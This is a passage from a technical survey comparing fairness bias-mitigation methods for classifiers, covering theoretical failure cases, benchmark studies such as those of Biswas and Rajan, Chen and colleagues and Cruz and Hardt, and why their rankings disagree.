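Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because the ideal classifier accepts qualified women who are recorded as negative, which raises their measured false positive rate. Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data, because their absence distorts the selection rates. Suppose half of each sex is truly positive but half of the positive women are missing. The ideal classifier then accepts half of the men and only a third of the recorded women. To equalize these rates, the learner must also accept a quarter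 of the negative women. It would then accept 62.5% of women and 50% of men in the real population.

The weighting in the table is a variant of reweighing that changes only the disadvantaged group's weights. When both biases are present, their effects on the group's positive rate can cancel. Suppose a quarter of the men and six of 24 women are positive. If two thirds of the negative women are missing from the records and half of the positive women have the wrong label, the records contain three positives among 12 women. This is still a quarter, so every weight is 1 under either scheme. But half of the women who deserve acceptance have negative labels, and nothing in training pushes the classifier to accept them.

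These results assume that the ideal classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each. They also assume that the bias occurs at random, whereas reject option classification assumes that it affects borderline cases. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also allowed the ideal classifier's error rate to vary between people, and found conditions under which demographic parity succeeds too. Their proof relies on separate cut-offs for each group, which can undo these biases because the biases distort the probabilities but keep the members of each group in the same order.

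Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested reweighing and a penalty similar to the prejudice remover's on simulated data with known true labels. The fairer classifiers were better than the ordinary classifier when measured against the true labels, by a margin that grew with the amount of label bias, though they sometimes looked worse when measured against the biased labels. These simulations assumed that true labels do not depend on the group. When Wick and colleagues dropped this assumption, using COMPAS records with added label bias, fairness lowered accuracy when the added bias was small and improved it only when the added bias was large.

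They then removed some positive members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Both methods overcompensated, treating the advantaged group unfairly, and became less accurate. A version that applied the penalty to a representative set of unlabelled records kept the selection rates nearly equal.

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explained the overcompensation with a general proof. If people are missing from the data in this way, even the truly fair model can show a demographic parity gap on the remaining records, so forcing the gap to zero overcorrects.

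They also derived a check on whether random mislabelling could have produced a given dataset from a world with equal positive rates. The ten applicants fail it if job type is the only other feature. Every woman who applied for a board or healthcare job has a positive label, but if the employer had changed a random share of positive women to negative, some of these women would probably have negative labels too. The women's true rate of positives must then be the recorded 40%, and similar reasoning puts the men's between 60% and 80%. Either the true rates differ or the employer's bias depended on job type, which the theory excludes, though ten people are too few to settle the matter.

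Passing the check does not show a developer how to correct the data, because several patterns of bias usually fit the same records and each implies different cut-offs. Favier and colleagues conclude that choosing between these patterns requires prior knowledge or assumptions about how the bias arose.

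## Benchmark comparisons of the methods

A benchmark runs several methods on the same datasets with the same base classifiers. In every benchmark that includes at least three of the five methods, the best method depends on the dataset and the measure. Reweighing seldom does harm, but in any particular case another method usually does better. The reject option method and the equalized odds correction can close large gaps between groups, with a loss of accuracy that ranges from negligible to severe. The prejudice remover does better than adversarial debiasing in some studies and worse in others.

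### The usual design

A typical benchmark uses a few public datasets, such as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with one protected attribute at a time. The researcher splits the records at random, often with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and trains base classifiers such as logistic regression or a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). The researcher then applies each method, usually in its AIF360 version, and measures accuracy and one or more gaps between groups on the test records.

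Results from a single split of the data can be misleading, as the diabetes experiment by Yata and colleagues showed, so researchers repeat the procedure with new splits. They then use a significance test to assess whether a method's results differ from the base classifier's by more than the variation between splits would explain.

Many papers test bias mitigation methods less thoroughly than the benchmark comparisons do. Hort and colleagues found that the 324 publications with experiments in their survey used an average of 2.7 datasets, and 90% used four or fewer. About 70% tried their method with only one type of classifier. Only 143 reported how many data splits they ran, most often ten or five. Together, the publications used 109 different fairness measures, which makes their results hard to combine.

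Most papers compare a new method with the unmodified classifier, but 44% of publications on pre-processing methods, 36% on in-processing and 31% on post-processing include no other bias mitigation method in the comparison. Those that do tend to choose methods from the same stage, so a paper on reweighted data is more likely to test other ways of changing data than group thresholds. Independent benchmarks provide the missing comparisons, and the toolkits make these benchmarks practical. Most of the benchmarks test the method of Hardt and colleagues in its stricter form, equalized odds.

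### Scoring a trade-off

A smaller gap usually comes with lower accuracy, so a benchmark has to compare methods that differ in both. It can plot each result as a point, with the gap on one axis and accuracy on the other. A method with an adjustable setting, such as η in the prejudice remover or θ in the reject option method, produces a curve as the setting changes. Reweighing has no such setting, so it produces a single point.

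One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. In the 2012 test of the prejudice remover, for example, the two-model naive Bayes method dominated the penalty at η = 15 but not at η = 5, where the penalty gave higher accuracy but a wider gap. The undominated results form the Pareto frontier, and the choice among them depends on how much accuracy a developer will give up for a smaller gap.

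A developer can always shrink a gap by making the classifier worse for everyone, so a plot of this kind does not show whether a method achieved anything difficult. Max Hort, Jie Zhang and two co-authors presented a test for this, called Fairea, at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2021. Fairea replaces a random 10% of the base classifier's decisions with the more common label in the data, then does the same with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same decision and the gap is zero. The line through the resulting points is the baseline that a useful method should beat.

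In the example of the ten applicants, the classifier with a cut-off of 50 matches every label and has a demographic parity gap of 40 points. The more common label is positive, with six of the ten. If Fairea replaces half of the decisions with acceptances, the expected gap falls to 20 points and the expected accuracy to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. If it replaces all of them, the gap is zero and accuracy is 60%. The table compares this baseline with the reject option method at three widths of the band.

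| θ | Size of the gap | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy at the same gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 20 points | 90% | 80% | Good trade-off |
| 0.7 | 0 | 80% | 60% | Good trade-off |
| 0.9 | 20 points, in favour of women | 70% | 80% | Poor trade-off |

Fairea also calls a result a win-win if accuracy rises and the gap shrinks, a lose-lose if accuracy falls and the gap grows, and an inverted trade-off if both rise. The verdict depends on which gap is measured. In the example, the base classifier has no equal opportunity gap, but θ = 0.7 creates one of 25 points. The same decisions are therefore a good trade-off under demographic parity and a lose-lose under equal opportunity.

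Good trade-offs also get a score, the area between the result and the baseline. At θ = 0.65, accuracy is 10 points higher than the baseline's at the same gap, and the gap is 10 points smaller than the baseline's at the same accuracy. At θ = 0.7, both differences are 20 points, so the area is four times as large.

Fairea's baseline is easy to beat. A logistic regression on Adult has an accuracy of about 85% and a gap of about 18 points between men and women. The baseline closes the gap at an accuracy of about 75%, the share of people with low incomes, so it loses 10 points. Under Kamiran and Calders' formula, random reversals within the smaller group lose only 0.7 × 1/3 × 18, or about 4 points. Fairea can therefore rate a method a "good trade-off" even if it does worse than random reversals within one group.

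The test also does not work for some measures. Chen and colleagues could not build a baseline for the difference in error rates, because giving everyone the same decision does not make the groups' error rates equal. If the employer accepted all ten applicants, the error rate would be 20% for men and 60% for women.

Even so, when Hort et al. tested 12 methods, 15% of the results were worse than the baseline and another 34% were less accurate and more biased than the original model.

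### Forty models from Kaggle

In *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, Biswas and Rajan (2020) tested 40 highly rated models from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code and compete. There were eight models for each of five datasets: German Credit, Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, loan applications to the lender Home Credit, and the passenger list of the Titanic. They applied seven AIF360 methods to each model over ten random splits and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 7 by how much they reduced bias on seven fairness measures. The table gives the mean ranks of the five methods, with equalized odds in place of equal opportunity.

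| Method | All 40 models | 10 least biased | 10 most biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option method | 2.93 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 3.00 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Reweighing | 3.03 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 4.98 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Equalized odds | 5.18 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

The top three methods are nearly tied overall, but the order depends on how biased the model was to begin with. Reweighing did best on the least biased models and poorly on the most biased ones, while equalized odds rose from last on the least biased to second on the most biased. On the five least biased models, all three post-processing methods in the study, including a calibrated version of equalized odds, increased bias. Of the 40 models, adversarial debiasing reduced bias in 31, the reject option method in 29, equalized odds in 15 and the prejudice remover in 14.

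Biswas and Rajan conclude that post-processing suits models with a lot of bias and that earlier intervention suits models with little. However, their data cannot fully separate the effect of the amount of bias from that of the dataset, because four of the five most biased models predict who survived the Titanic and four of the five least biased use German Credit. The reject option method ranked first on all eight Titanic models. It cut the gap between the sexes in predicted survival from 64–81 percentage points to about 4, while accuracy fell from about 81% to 65%. It is unclear what closing this gap would achieve, since classifiers are not used to decide who survives a shipwreck.

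The ranks also don't account for lost accuracy. A post-processing method reduced bias the most in 21 of the 40 models, and performance fell every time, with accuracy down by an average of 7.5%. For one Adult model, reported accuracy fell from 84.5% to 26.1% after the reject option method was applied. About a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so the corrected model must have predicted a high income for nearly everyone, which closes any gap between groups. Adversarial debiasing ranked first on a Home Credit model whose accuracy fell from 88.3% to 23.8%.

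Reweighing ranked first on seven models and changed their accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but the reported figures suggest that it may not have changed the predictions at all. In all seven models, the equal opportunity gap, the average odds difference and both measures that compare individuals are the same to three decimal places before and after reweighing. Only the measures that depend on each group's share of positive labels changed.

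This pattern would appear if the weights had been used to calculate the measures but had not changed the model. One Adult model had gaps of 4.1 points in true positive rates and 2.1 points in false positive rates. If the weights give each group a positive rate of about 24%, the same predictions have a demographic parity gap of 0.24 × 4.1 + 0.76 × 2.1, or about 2.6 points. Biswas and Rajan report 2.4 points after reweighing, down from 7.9. The rank of 3.03 is therefore weak evidence that reweighing works.

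### Seventeen variants on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment and scored it with Fairea. They tested AIF360's ten methods and two from software engineering research, for a total of 17 variants because some of the AIF360 methods came in several versions that target different measures. The eight tasks were Adult and COMPAS with sex and with race, German Credit with sex and with age, bank marketing with age, and a medical survey with race. They used seven base classifiers, including four neural networks, and repeated every combination on 50 random splits.

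The study compared results using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of results tends to be higher than another, and Cohen's d, which expresses the size of a difference in standard deviations. Cohen's d is useful because, with 50 repetitions, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

Averaged over 11 performance measures, performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, and the drop was also large in 42% of all cases. Accuracy fell in 66%. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases, with 59% for the demographic parity gap, 52% for the equal opportunity gap and 24% for the difference in error rates. In a quarter of the Fairea scores, the method worsened both fairness and overall performance, as measured by accuracy or another metric.

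The next table gives the results for the five methods. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 17 and are averages over the 56 combinations of task and base classifier. The last column shows the share of cases in which each variant had the best trade-off.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 13% |
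| Prejudice remover | 7 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 18% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16% |
| Equalized odds | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4% |
| Reject option, targeting demographic parity | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 17% |
| Reject option, targeting average odds | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 23% |
| Reject option, targeting equal opportunity | 11 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 19% |

Reweighing harmed performance least often of the 17 variants, significantly reducing it in 27% of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the method adding no noise to the data, since it leaves features and labels unchanged. Reweighing also had the highest share of win-win or good trade-offs, at 77%, and a lose-lose result in 12% of cases. Yet it was the best variant in only 13% of cases, because a method that makes modest improvements on almost every task often does less well than one that suits the particular task.

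Adversarial debiasing kept accuracy but ranked thirteenth on the equal opportunity gap, although AIF360's version aims at equalized odds. A weak adversary may be the reason, since the original toolkit code sets α far below the values in the 2018 paper. Equalized odds post-processing ranked fifth on the equal opportunity gap and fourth on the average odds difference, but randomly reversing predictions lowered its accuracy so much that it was the best choice in only 4% of cases.

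The reject option method ranks near the bottom on accuracy but near the top on balanced accuracy, probably because AIF360's search maximises balanced accuracy. The search also allows a fairness gap of up to 5 points, which may explain why the method ranked only seventh on equal opportunity even when it targeted that measure.

Targeting one fairness measure can also worsen another. The version that targets demographic parity worsened both accuracy and the demographic parity gap in 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the average odds difference in 22.6%. The version that targets average odds worsened accuracy and the demographic parity gap in 32.0% of runs, and accuracy and the average odds difference in 17.3%.

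Fairway, one of the two methods from software engineering, was the best variant overall, with the best trade-off in 30% of cases. It removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together. The variants' shares add up to more than 100% because Fairea does not score win-win results, so all variants with a win-win result in the same case tie for first place.

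The results varied widely between tasks. The table shows how often three of the methods had the best trade-off on each one.

| Task | Reweighing | Prejudice remover | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Adult, race | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| COMPAS, sex | 4% | 14% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 13% | 54% | 63% |
| German Credit, sex | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| German Credit, age | 28% | 0% | 0% |
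| Bank marketing, age | 43% | 7% | 0% |
| Medical survey, race | 9% | 32% | 28% |

On COMPAS, adversarial debiasing was the best method in 63% of cases when the protected attribute was race and in none when it was sex. The results also depended on the base classifier, as good trade-offs made up 39% of them with logistic regression and 27% with random forests. A developer who relies on a published ranking from another task, or even from another attribute in the same data, may therefore pick the wrong method.

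### Health records

In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) compared 12 methods, including all five covered here, on health data. Their seven datasets have between 677 and 73,450 patients and give 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They trained six base classifiers on each combination and counted how many of 11 fairness measures the results satisfied, treating a difference below 0.15 as fair. This threshold is loose, since a 14-percentage-point gap in selection rates would pass. They kept the toolkits' default settings wherever possible. For the method of Hardt and colleagues, they ran both AIF360's equalized odds version and Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer.

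The study ranked the methods within each stage, separately for datasets with more balanced and less balanced groups and labels. On the ten less balanced combinations, equalized odds satisfied the most measures among the post-processing methods, ahead of the reject option method. The prejudice remover came first among the in-processing methods, although adversarial debiasing did equally well on the most skewed datasets. Reweighing came third of five pre-processing methods. On the one balanced combination, reweighing and ThresholdOptimizer came first in their stages.

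These rankings are uncertain because most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant, especially among the in-processing methods. The order also depended on how Criscuolo and colleagues compared the groups' rates. For the equal opportunity gap on skewed datasets, the reject option method did best when they used the ratio of the rates, and equalized odds did best when they used the difference.

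The loss of accuracy varied widely. In a model that predicts survival among AIDS patients, with race as the protected attribute, equalized odds raised the number of satisfied measures from 5 to 10 and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 84.4%. In the worst case, equalized odds lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The largest drop with the prejudice remover was about 10 percentage points.

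On the balanced dataset, which records hospital readmissions of diabetic patients, the unmodified models already satisfied between 9 and 11 measures. Criscuolo and colleagues take this as a sign that mitigation is sometimes unnecessary and that accurate models can be fair. However, the most accurate model was right 61.6% of the time, compared with about 57% for always predicting the more common label, and a model that can hardly tell patients apart has little scope to treat groups differently.

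The reject option search did not converge on the readmission data, so Criscuolo and colleagues cut the dataset to 5,000 records and five features. AIF360's equalized odds code often failed with a division by zero when a group was very small, so they reduced the number of splits.

### Data with privacy protection

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) also tests reweighing, the reject option method and equalized odds, using synthetic records. An organisation that cannot share its real records may publish synthetic ones with similar statistics instead. Adding noise while generating them can provide differential privacy, but it can also widen the gaps between groups. A setting called ε controls the level of protection, and larger values protect less. At ε = 0.05, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 5%.

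Angelozzi and Arcolezi used Adult, COMPAS, more recent census data from Utah, and a simulated dataset with built-in bias. They trained three kinds of classifier on either the original training records or synthetic versions, with 12 values of ε and 20 random repetitions. They always measured accuracy and gaps on real records, and they tuned the post-processing methods on a separate fifth of the real data.

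Of the eight AIF360 methods tested, the most reliable were the reject option method, equalized odds and reweighing. The first two were often on or near the Pareto frontier and kept working at different levels of privacy. Reweighing consistently narrowed the demographic parity gap but did little for the equal opportunity gap, as expected from its design, and it measurably lowered accuracy. Changing ε had little effect on the size of the correction, which suggests that reweighing reaches its limit early.

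This ranking differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who found reweighing stronger than either post-processing method on overall trade-offs. The two studies used different data, classifiers and trade-off scores, so neither result disproves the other. Angelozzi and Arcolezi limit their conclusions to the kind of synthetic data they used.

Ranking methods on a single measure can make one look better than it is, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) offers one reason why. It divides a model's total unfairness into miscalibration and imbalance, and applies this division to the AIF360 toolkit's reweighing, equalized odds and reject option methods, among others. Methods that reduced one part tended to increase the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which increased the total. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a conflict of the same form between calibrated scores and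 equal error rates.

### Results across the studies

The table below lists the four studies that rank or grade the methods. An asterisk marks results for equalized odds, which the study tested instead of equal opportunity. Criscuolo and colleagues rank methods within a stage, so their entries do not show whether, for example, reweighing did better than the prejudice remover.

| Method | Biswas and Rajan: mean rank among 7 methods | Chen and colleagues: share of cases with the best trade-off, among 17 variants | Criscuolo and colleagues: rank within its stage | Angelozzi and Arcolezi: grade among 8 methods |
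|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 3.03, possibly with unchanged predictions | 13%, and the most win-win or good trade-offs | Third of five on less balanced data, first on balanced data | Reliable for demographic parity, with some loss of accuracy |
| Prejudice remover | 4.98 | 18% | First or joint first of three on less balanced data | Not tested |
| Adversarial debiasing | 3.00 | 16% | Joint first on the most skewed data, otherwise joint second | Not tested |
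| Equality of opportunity | 5.18* | 4%* | First of four on less balanced data*; ThresholdOptimizer first on balanced data | Among the best trade-offs* |
| Reject option classification | 2.93 | 17% to 23%, depending on the target | Joint second or joint third of four | Among the best trade-offs |

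## Why rankings change from study to study

Benchmarks disagree about the best method partly because they compare the methods differently. Many test sets are too small to separate methods that differ by a few percentage points. Some methods run on a better base model or get more tuning than others, and researchers choose among many fairness measures, cut-offs and ways of grouping people. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) corrected for two of these differences and found that applying group thresholds to the most accurate model did at least as well as every other method they tested. They did not test reweighing, the prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing or reject option classification, so their result does not rank the five methods.

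### Small test sets

The gap in a test set is only an estimate of the gap in the wider population. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the two, depends on each group's selection rate, s, and number of people, n:

standard error of the gap = √[ s_a(1 − s_a)/n_a + s_d(1 − s_d)/n_d ]

German Credit has 1,000 records, so a 30% test set holds 300 people, about 93 women and 207 men. If a classifier accepts 70% of each group, the standard error of the difference between their acceptance rates is √(0.21/207 + 0.21/93) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. A measured gap of 10 points would not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

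A 5-point difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. If the methods were tested on different people, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points. Testing both on the same people removes some of the noise, but a 5-point difference can still result from different decisions about just five women.

Gaps in error rates are noisier because each error rate uses only some of the records. The false positive rate, for example, uses only the bad credit risks, who are about 90 of the 300 people. If 28 of them are women and the false positive rate is 50% for both sexes, the standard error of the gap is 11 percentage points.

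Many studies also report the absolute value of the gap, so noise makes every method look worse than it is. With a standard error of 5.7 points, a classifier with no gap in the population will show an average absolute gap of about 4.6 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take a test set of about 9,800 people.

Measured results vary about as much as the formula predicts. In *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary classifier ten times on each dataset, with a new data split and random seed each time. The table gives the average gaps between men and women in percentage points, with the standard deviation over the ten runs.

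| Dataset | Records | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 4.7 | 19.7 ± 6.0 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| Census income, newer data | 195,665 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |

Han, Chi and colleagues recommend against using German Credit to test fairness methods. The demographic parity gap on Adult is fairly stable, but the equal opportunity gap is not, because few women in the data are high earners.

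### Data splits and preparation

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to draw attention to this instability. It compared four fairness methods, including the prejudice remover and two-model naive Bayes, on five datasets with ten random splits each. The smallest dataset, from a US Supreme Court case about fire department promotions, has 118 records, so each test set held about 39 people.

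Friedler and colleagues found that no method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all the datasets, and that a single method's results varied widely from one random split to another. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, one method seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much that they thought it might be a less desirable choice. They recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits.

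Repeating the train/test split keeps a ranking from depending on one lucky split, but every split reuses the same people. A significance test that treats fifty splits of German Credit as fifty independent samples will therefore make the differences between methods look more certain than they are.

Data preparation matters too. Friedler and colleagues recorded race either in several categories or only as white and non-white. For one method, which adjusts the features before training, this choice didn't affect accuracy with most classifiers, but with support vector machines accuracy was consistently higher with two categories. *FairPrep* (2019) tested some of the same methods and datasets with stricter evaluation and added data cleaning, and found that both can change how well a method appears to work.

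Han, Chi and colleagues compared the accuracies that earlier papers had reported on the same datasets and found that they varied by 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German Credit. A method may therefore beat another paper's published figure by 2 points only because the data were prepared differently.

### Unequal base models

The choice of base model can matter more than the choice of fairness method. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that logistic regression predicted high incomes from recent census data with 77.1% accuracy, while gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 79.7%. AIF360's prejudice remover works only with logistic regression and its adversarial debiasing uses its own neural network, whereas group thresholds work with any model's scores. If a study tests a new method with boosted trees and an older one with logistic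 regression, the base model alone would give the new method a 2.6-point advantage in accuracy on this task.

The second problem is that methods leave gaps of different sizes between groups' error rates. Developers usually apply the method of Hardt and colleagues so that the error rates match exactly, while most training methods leave some gap. A method with a 5-point gap and 79% accuracy is not obviously better or worse than one with no gap and 77% accuracy.

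Cruz and Hardt solve both problems with a step they call unprocessing. It gives each group the cut-off that makes a trained model's decisions as accurate as possible, whether or not the training included a fairness method. This removes the fairness adjustment but keeps the model's scores, so it shows how accurate the underlying model is.

For example, if the ten applicants' original scores were exact probabilities, reweighing would raise F2's score from 40 to 60 and F3's from 76 to 88, and lower M4's from 69 to 45 and M5's from 30 to 14. With a cut-off of 50, the employer would then hire F2 and reject M4, and its decisions would match eight of the ten labels. Unprocessing sets the cut-offs at about 69 for women and 27 for men, and the decisions then match all ten. The reweighed scores keep all the information in the original scores, and the two models differ only in where the cut-offs fall.

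Cruz and Hardt used this step in the following comparison:

1. They trained 1,000 models on 60% of each dataset. These came from 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, with 50 random choices of settings for each.
2. They unprocessed every model on a validation set of 20% of the records.
3. They picked the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and ignored fairness in this choice.
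4. They gave that model new group cut-offs, choosing the most accurate ones that kept the equalized odds gap within a limit. They repeated this for limits from zero upwards, in steps of one percentage point.
5. On the remaining 20% of the records, they compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 models in their original form.

The equalized odds gap here is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. In one of the paper's examples, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for random decisions.

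### What unprocessing showed

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on five prediction tasks from United States census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and on a smaller medical survey. They tested 11 scenarios, some with four racial groups and some with two. In every scenario, applying group thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat using any other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

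The comparison was fair to the competing methods, which included two that change the data and three that change the training, each tested with many settings. One of the training methods took about ten times as long to run as ordinary boosted trees. On two of the five census tasks, the most accurate model was an ordinary one. On the other three, it was a set of boosted trees trained with a fairness method. That method helped by producing more accurate scores, and applying a separate threshold to each group's scores could then produce any gap between groups.

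This agrees with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues that correcting a nearly perfect score gives nearly the best fair decisions. Woodworth and colleagues built cases where correction fails badly, but Cruz and Hardt found no sign of them in real data. They think boosted trees probably come close to the true probabilities on tabular data of this kind. They did not test images or text, where this may not be true.

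Dataset size also matters. A fifth of the smallest census task is about 120,000 records, which is plenty for choosing thresholds. Putzel's corrections on datasets of fewer than 6,000 records lowered accuracy and did not narrow the disparity. The two results are consistent if group thresholds work well but need a good score and a large validation set.

The curve is also available only to a decision maker who knows each person's group and may use it. A lender who may not use it needs to compare methods that make decisions without the protected attribute, and Cruz and Hardt's result does not show which of those is best. Benchmarks often mix the two kinds of method, sometimes under the same name. The original prejudice remover has separate weights for each group, but Han, Chi and colleagues apply its penalty to a network that does not receive the protected attribute. Their version has less information,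 so lower accuracy at the same gap would not show that the penalty itself is weaker.

### Tuning and default settings

Most fairness methods have a setting that controls their strength, and neural networks add others, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the batch size (the number of examples per step). The Fair Fairness Benchmark, by Han, Chi and colleagues, fixed the shared settings so that every method would train under the same conditions. It covers 45,079 experiments with seven in-processing methods on tables, photographs and online comments.

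Penalty methods were much easier to control than adversarial ones. For most methods, a larger penalty setting gave a smaller fairness gap, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, with no consistent relation between accuracy and fairness, even though the benchmark used gradient reversal to stabilize training. Across all methods, fairness varied more than accuracy from run to run on tables and photographs. Han, Chi and colleagues got stable results by stopping training only after the learning rate was very small.

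The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) penalty had the best overall trade-off. It compares pairs of people in a training batch to measure whether those with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group. The prejudice remover did less well.

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) then reran the benchmark's code on seven tabular datasets, using seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size for each. On Adult, the prejudice remover and a simple penalty on the demographic parity gap matched HSIC under some settings and sometimes beat it. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, while adversarial debiasing gave good fairness scores. HSIC was also not the clear winner on COMPAS and German Credit, which are small datasets trained with small batches that give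 HSIC fewer pairs to compare. Averaging over all the datasets had hidden this weakness.

When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best results across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is often not enough to choose between tuned methods. Their study covers only in-processing methods. Also, the best of many runs can reflect luck as well as good settings, especially on a dataset as small as German Credit.

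Researchers also suggest comparing running time and stability. On the newer census income data, an ordinary network took about 7 minutes to train, adversarial debiasing 8 and the prejudice remover 10, so a developer can try more settings of adversarial debiasing than of the prejudice remover in the same time. To assess stability, they measured the share of people whose predictions changed between models of similar accuracy. On Adult, this share was 17% for ordinary training, 34% for the prejudice remover and 47% for adversarial debiasing. The prejudice remover was more stable than ordinary training on some datasets and far less stable on others, while adversarial debiasing was unstable on nearly all of them.

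Tuning every method properly takes a lot of computing time. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes a separate search for each method on each image dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Some ordinary training choices mattered a great deal, above all whether the network started from pretrained weights. A developer with limited computing time could therefore tune those choices first.

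Comparisons that keep AIF360's default settings apply the prejudice remover and adversarial debiasing far more weakly than the original papers did. The defaults are η = 1 for the prejudice remover and α = 0.1 for adversarial debiasing. For the prejudice remover, Friedler and colleagues also used η = 1 as the default but searched values up to 300. Ganesh and colleagues used 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, in different code whose values may not be on the same scale. Readers can't tell from the name "prejudice remover" how strong a penalty a study applied.

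### Measures and cut-offs

Different fairness measures can rank the same methods differently, as the ten applicants show. Friedler and colleagues found that most measures in use fall into two clusters. One is based on selection rates and includes the demographic parity gap and the disparate impact ratio. The other is based on error rates within each group. Because measures in the same cluster rise and fall together, Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting one selection-rate measure along with the groups' error rates, and adding new measures only if they behave differently.

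This freedom of choice also lets a researcher or company search for a flattering result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this. Inter-metric hacking means trying several fairness measures and reporting the most favourable. Intra-metric hacking means running many tests with a single measure. The second is a form of p-hacking, which is repeating an analysis in different ways until a result looks significant. The usual statistical corrections for multiple tests can guard against it.

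In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, the average gap between men and women on the German Credit dataset was 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. An analyst who tried ten random splits and reported only the smallest gap could typically show one of about a point without changing the method.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how far such choices can move a result. They used multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology that runs every reasonable combination of an analyst's choices instead of one. Their models predicted which people on low incomes have public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. Nine design decisions, such as whether to include race as a feature, how to group ages and which learner to use, gave 61,440 combinations. They measured fairness by the larger of the two equalized odds differences, which runs from 0 (equal)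 to 1.

The fairness results covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were almost unrelated to performance, with a correlation of 0.15 with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases the model finds and the share of its positive predictions that are right. Many models with similar F1 scores therefore had very different fairness results.

Two decisions explained most of the variation. How the data were split into training and test sets accounted for 37.5%, the final cut-off for 8.1%, and the combination of the two for another 31.3%. Treating the lowest-scoring 10% of people as uninsured gave the least fair models when the split kept the share of insured people equal in both sets, but on average the fairest models with every other kind of split. An analyst who studied one choice at a time would have missed that the cut-off's effect depended on the split.

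Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and changed only the evaluation. They compared all racial groups with one another or white people with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and tested on everyone or on a subset such as citizens or residents of Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst results differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

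Part of this spread is probably sampling noise. The measure takes the largest difference between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up 0.01% of the data. In a group with one insured person in the test set, the true positive rate can only be 0 or 1. Merging the small groups removes this noise but can also hide real unfairness towards one of them, so neither evaluation is clearly right. The study used only models without bias mitigation. Still, if the evaluation alone can move a score by 0.9, a much smaller difference between two methods means little unless both were evaluated the same way.

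### Flaws in the standard datasets

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the dataset is unusual. The Adult dataset's income cut-off of $50,000 was high for 1994, when the median income in the United States was $26,000. About 76% of people fell below the cut-off, as did 88% of black people and 89% of women. A model can therefore be very accurate for these two groups by nearly always predicting a low income. A logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of black people and 92.7% of women. This differs from the common pattern of models doing worse on disadvantaged groups.

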